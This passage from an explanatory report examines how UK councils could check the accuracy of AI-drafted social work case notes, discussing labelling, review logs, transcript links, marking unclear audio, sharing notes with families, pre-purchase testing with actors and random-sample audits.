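The Ada Lovelace Institute makes more recommendations, many of them for central government. It wants ministers to make every council publish its use of these tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a public register that Newcastle already uses. It also wants wider pilots and a What Works Centre for AI in Public Services, which would run evaluations and share the results. Local Government Lawyer reports that the institute asks regulators and councils for guidance on using the tools in statutory processes and formal proceedings,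 with advice from a board of people who have received care. According to BASW, the institute also wants research into how much human oversight is enough.

The What Works Centre would probably improve accuracy the most, because at least 85 councils use these tools and few councils can afford a thorough evaluation. The register would help a court less, because a barrister could learn from it that a council uses Beam Notes, but not whether the tool drafted the note of a particular visit.

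Natalie Byrom, a former technology adviser to the courts service, is concerned with who owns the technology. Her report for the Nuffield Family Justice Observatory, *Delegated by default?*, came out in autumn 2026. Hilborne (2026), in *Family law AI tools “could make conflict worse”*, quotes her argument that the government used to build and own the justice system's technology on purpose, and has drifted into relying on private suppliers because of tight budgets, a disappointing £1bn court reform programme and the arrival of generative AI. She calls the resulting protections a "patchwork" that is "wholly inadequate". Her recommendations cover governance, transparency and consumer protection, according to ExChange Wales' *Delegated By Default?*

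Byrom writes mainly about courts and people without lawyers, but councils also depend on private suppliers. A council buys from Beam, which buys its models from companies the council has no contract with. Byrom also notes that Microsoft advises against using Copilot in ways that could affect someone's legal status or rights. A care assessment could plainly affect a person's rights. Microsoft's advice does not bind a judge, but a council that relies on Copilot for care assessments should not expect Microsoft to defend the result.

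Neither the government nor Beam appears to have answered JUSTICE directly. The Department for Education published guidance ten weeks after Legal Futures reported JUSTICE's warning, but it is voluntary and covers only England. Some councils have acted on their own. Stephen Morgan told the CELCIS webinar that Dumfries and Galloway had trained 1,100 staff and given Beam 10 or 20 anonymised examples of good case notes as models for its templates. The council's managers also check the quality of finished records.

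### Labelling AI-drafted notes

The Ada Lovelace Institute wants the government to make AI-generated care records clearly identifiable, for instance with "watermarks", according to CASCAIDr. A guardian or a parent's solicitor who sees such a label knows to ask for the transcript and the audio, ideally while they still exist, though the label doesn't correct any errors by itself.

It is easy to add a label at the top of a note, but the label would not follow a line that a colleague copied into a chronology. The case management system could instead prompt social workers to record how each note was made, then copy the answer into any document that draws on the note.

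The answer needs to be more precise than "AI-assisted". CASCAIDr reports that some social workers let the tool record and summarise a visit, some record the visit but write their own report, and some dictate their notes to the tool afterwards. A lawyer who wanted to know what a mother said would look for a recording of her in the first two cases, but in the third the audio would contain only the social worker's voice.

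Identifying AI drafts later from their style proved unreliable in Victoria and will probably get harder. Managers in Dumfries and Galloway check that records "don't look as though they've been developed by artificial intelligence". Morgan wants each record to be personal to the child, which is a good aim, but this editing also removes signs of AI drafting that a reader might have noticed.

Labelling a record as AI-generated does not settle how much weight a court should give it compared with a manual one, a question Oliver Bruff raised at the same webinar.

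### Logging who checked the note

A log could record who opened the draft, how long they had it open, what they changed and when they approved it. This would show when someone approved a draft too quickly to have read it. A 900-word summary takes about three and a half minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so a social worker who approved one after 30 seconds did not read it all.

It is worth knowing how a social worker checked an AI draft, because practice varies. Some of Bruff's interviewees checked so thoroughly, line by line, that they saved no time, while others read the draft for two minutes and pasted it in. A signature doesn't show how carefully a report was checked. The independent social worker in the Cornwall case said she had reviewed her reports, yet some still contained Copilot's comments.

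People outside the profession also care whether anyone checks the AI's work. In an experiment, Jed Meers, a legal researcher at the University of York, and his colleagues randomly gave carers in England one of three accounts of a social care assessment. In one the social worker took notes by hand, in another she checked an AI summary, and in the third she used an AI summary with no mention of a check. Ratings fell sharply on almost every measure when the account mentioned no check. With a check, the carers rated the AI version as more transparent than handwritten notes, but worse for privacy and for treating someone as a person. They were judging a written scenario about adult care, so the result may not hold for parents under investigation. The experiment also measured trust, which a council could win by promising a check that its staff have no time to do.

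A log of how long social workers keep each AI-generated draft open would not show when someone reads carefully but believes a plausible fabrication. Staff could also defeat the timer by leaving the draft open without reading it. Storing the logs would cost very little, but staff may reasonably dislike having their reading timed.

The log would also have to cover two systems, because a social worker can edit the draft in Beam's software and again after pasting it into the council's system. Bruff said some councils were thinking about automating the transfer, which would make a complete log much easier. Morgan said he would refuse to use Magic Notes if it could write directly to the council's system, because a person has to take responsibility for the record. He is right about the responsibility, but a social worker can paste a draft without reading it. A system could import the draft automatically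 and mark it as unapproved until the social worker has opened and accepted it.

The first draft is the most useful thing to log. It takes up only a few kilobytes, so the council could keep it long after deleting the audio.

### Linking the summary to the transcript

Some software lets a reader click a sentence in the summary to see the part of the transcript it came from. Abridge, an American company that makes AI scribes for doctors, offers this and can also play the matching audio. The feature is therefore practical, but its existence doesn't show that busy people use it or catch more errors when they do.

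Linking each sentence to its source would work best for catching mistakes made by the language model. In the invented case of Leanne, her social worker, Priya, could click on the sentence about suicide and might find that Leanne had been talking about her relationship. Links would also make important passages quicker to replay. If finding and hearing each one took 30 seconds instead of three minutes, Priya could check five statements in two and a half minutes.

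Morgan said that Magic Notes users can already ask what a particular person said about a subject and get that person's words from the transcript. This helps social workers who suspect a mistake, but a link beside every sentence might also help those who don't.

A link that leads only to text can make matters worse when the speech recogniser caused the error. Kelly's invented sentence, "I can't do this any more", would link correctly to the transcript, so a reader might trust it more. Links also do little to reveal omissions, because a missing remark has no sentence to click on, and they would not expose a misleading selection of remarks. Durham University's account of medical scribes warns that they affect how others understand and remember a patient, and a summary can do that even when every line has a source.

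Links from the note to the transcript stop working once the council deletes the transcript. To preserve the evidence, the tool could copy the passage that supports each serious statement into the note. The council would then keep a few of the family's sentences permanently, which is much less intrusive than keeping the whole conversation.

### Marking what the tool could not hear

Marking silences and unclear speech would catch some errors that links miss. Kelly's transcript might read "no speech for six seconds" where the tool had invented a sentence, and "unclear" where it had written "pub". Tests of speech recognition support this approach, having found more invented text where speakers paused for longer. No published study appears to have tested such marks in social work.

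Marking low-confidence passages in the transcript would still miss errors that the transcription tool rated with high confidence. The language model could also fill a marked gap with a fluent sentence, so its instructions would have to require it to keep the mark in the summary.

Too many marks would be useless. If the tool flagged 2% of the 9,000 words in an hour's conversation, and the social worker spent ten seconds replaying each one, she would need:

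9,000 × 0.02 × 10 seconds = 1,800 seconds, or 30 minutes

Hardly any social workers would replay every unclear word after every visit. A better design would flag only the unclear words that support a statement in the summary, which might leave three or four to replay.

Some families' transcripts would also have more gaps than others', because speech recognition is less accurate for some accents. A marked gap is better than an invented sentence, but a father's explanation marked "unclear" is still missing from the record unless the social worker fills it in while she remembers it.

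### Showing the note to the family

A parent who reads the note can catch a misheard word, an invented remark, a missing explanation or a joke taken literally. None of the software measures covers all of these errors, because software can't check the note against what the parent meant.

The best evidence comes from American medicine. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care Notes* (Bell et al., 2020) reports a survey of patients at three healthcare organisations. Of nearly 23,000 who had read a note about themselves, 21% reported a mistake, and 42% of those considered it serious. These are patients' perceptions, and people who had found a mistake may have been more likely to respond. Still, the figures suggest that people who read their own notes notice many mistakes that professionals have missed.

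Parents in child protection cases have more reason than patients to dispute accurate notes, and more reason to be afraid of challenging errors. They are also unlikely to correct errors in their favour. In the Victorian case, for example, the parents probably would not have objected to the report's praise for their "age-appropriate toys".

Apart from translation and safety, the main difficulty is staff time. If a council sent out 1,000 notes a month and each took ten minutes to send and discuss, social workers would spend about 167 hours on them, roughly one full-time worker's monthly hours. The council could reduce this by sending only notes that contain an allegation or an admission.

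A quicker method is for the social worker to repeat the main points to the parent before leaving. Asking "You have one glass of wine once he's asleep, have I got that right?" takes a few seconds, and with an interpreter it works for a parent who can't read English well. This puts the parent's confirmation on the recording and helps the social worker remember it, but it can't catch anything the tool adds later.

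### Keeping some conversations away from the tool

According to CASCAIDr, some councils already bar AI transcription from statutory assessments, decisions about mental capacity or safeguarding. Others allow it in statutory work if the person consents and the social worker reviews the result. Bruff said some police forces had banned the tools from meetings between police, social workers and children because the forces doubted the tools' accuracy. A social worker may therefore be allowed to use the tools at some child protection meetings but not others.

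Excluding the tool prevents every error it could make, including unforeseen ones. But social workers would lose the time savings on some of their longest documents and have to rely on handwritten notes, which miss much of what people say.

A rule that requires turning the tool off is hard to apply to a child's first disclosure of abuse, because the social worker rarely knows it is coming. A boy might be talking about football when he says that his stepfather hurts him. If the tool is already running, turning it off could interrupt him, and the council would lose his exact words and the question that led to them, both of which a judge would want. The council should keep the recording and exclude only the AI summary, so that the social worker listens back and writes this part of the note herself.

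If a child says something frightening while the tool is off, the social worker should probably leave it off, because starting it then could stop the child talking. Social workers told Bruff's team that some children were uncomfortable with a recording device because of bad experiences in police interviews.

Excluding whole categories of meeting also misses evidence that comes up on ordinary visits, such as Kelly's chat over the kettle, which nobody would have thought of as high-risk. A rule about content would work better for such evidence. The social worker would have to listen to the relevant part of the recording before approving any AI-drafted statement about abuse, self-harm or violence. She would need the audio, but only for a few minutes.

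### Testing before purchase

Councils have little published evidence for comparing products. Only seven of the 45 justice and advice tools that Sargeant mapped had a public evaluation, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *AI rollout in UK justice system is outpacing scrutiny, new report warns*. Councils may also lack the expertise to test products themselves. Social Work England's *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work* lists a shortage of skills in buying and introducing AI among the barriers to its use.

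The Ada Lovelace Institute wants councils to define the outcomes they expect when they buy a tool (also reported by Social Work Today). For accuracy, a contract could set a maximum rate of serious errors, measured separately for children and for speakers with different accents, and let the council end the contract if the tool exceeded that rate.

The council could test this by having actors perform scripted home visits. Testers would know exactly what each person said, and the script could include a long silence, a television, two relatives talking at once and a mother who jokes about murdering her teenager. Every supplier could process the same recordings, and no real family's privacy would be at risk.

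Forty half-hour performances would produce 20 hours of audio, which should be enough to reveal common faults and large differences in accuracy between accents. It would probably miss a serious fabrication that happens once in 1,000 visits. The results would go out of date when the supplier changed its models, so the council should keep the recordings and repeat the test after each change.

A What Works Centre could make one shared set of test recordings, which would be far cheaper than having 85 councils hire actors. It would need to keep some of the recordings secret, or suppliers could tune their products to pass the test.

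Bruff said AI transcription tools in healthcare come under the rules for medical devices, with specific guidance on which ones staff may use. He described no equivalent control for social work. The National Audit Office's case study of the probation tool Justice Transcribe sets out its governance, testing and evaluation, and the lessons from each stage. Councils could copy that process, but they would need to measure serious errors as well as time.

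### Auditing a random sample

A council that compared a random sample of approved summaries with their recordings could estimate how many serious errors get past its social workers. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* summaries is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of summaries contained errors, the chance of finding none in an audit of 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. An audit of 300 that finds no errors therefore gives 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 1%. For any audit that finds no errors, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of summaries checked, which here is 3 ÷ 300, or 1%.

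The table applies this to the 50,000 summaries a year assumed earlier for a group of councils, and allows 90 minutes to check each one.

| Summaries checked, with no serious error found | Highest likely error rate | Serious errors a year that this would still allow | Auditors' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 3,000 | 75 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 500 | 450 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 | 4,500 hours |

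Checking 300 summaries would take just over a quarter of one full-time post, which a group of councils could afford. Checking 3,000 would take nearly three posts. Even with the larger audit, 50 families a year could have a serious falsehood on file, and the audit would not identify them. If the auditors found one serious error among 300 summaries, the highest likely rate of serious errors would rise to about 1.6%.

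The limit on the error rate is much looser for smaller groups. If one family in ten speaks English as a second language, a sample of 300 summaries would include about 30 from those families. Finding no errors in those 30 would show only that the group's error rate was probably below 10%. The council would need to check extra summaries from the groups it was most worried about.

Auditors have to listen to the recordings before the council deletes them. If the limit is 30 days, a council that waited until the end of the year would find only the last month's recordings. It could instead check about six a week, or about 300 a year. A computer should choose them, since social workers asked to volunteer examples would naturally pick their better ones. Families would also need to know that an auditor might listen.

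The count also has to start again whenever the supplier changes a model. Even the best audit result cannot establish what Leanne said in her kitchen on 3 February. Unless her visit was in the sample, nobody would have checked the note against the recording before the council deleted the audio.
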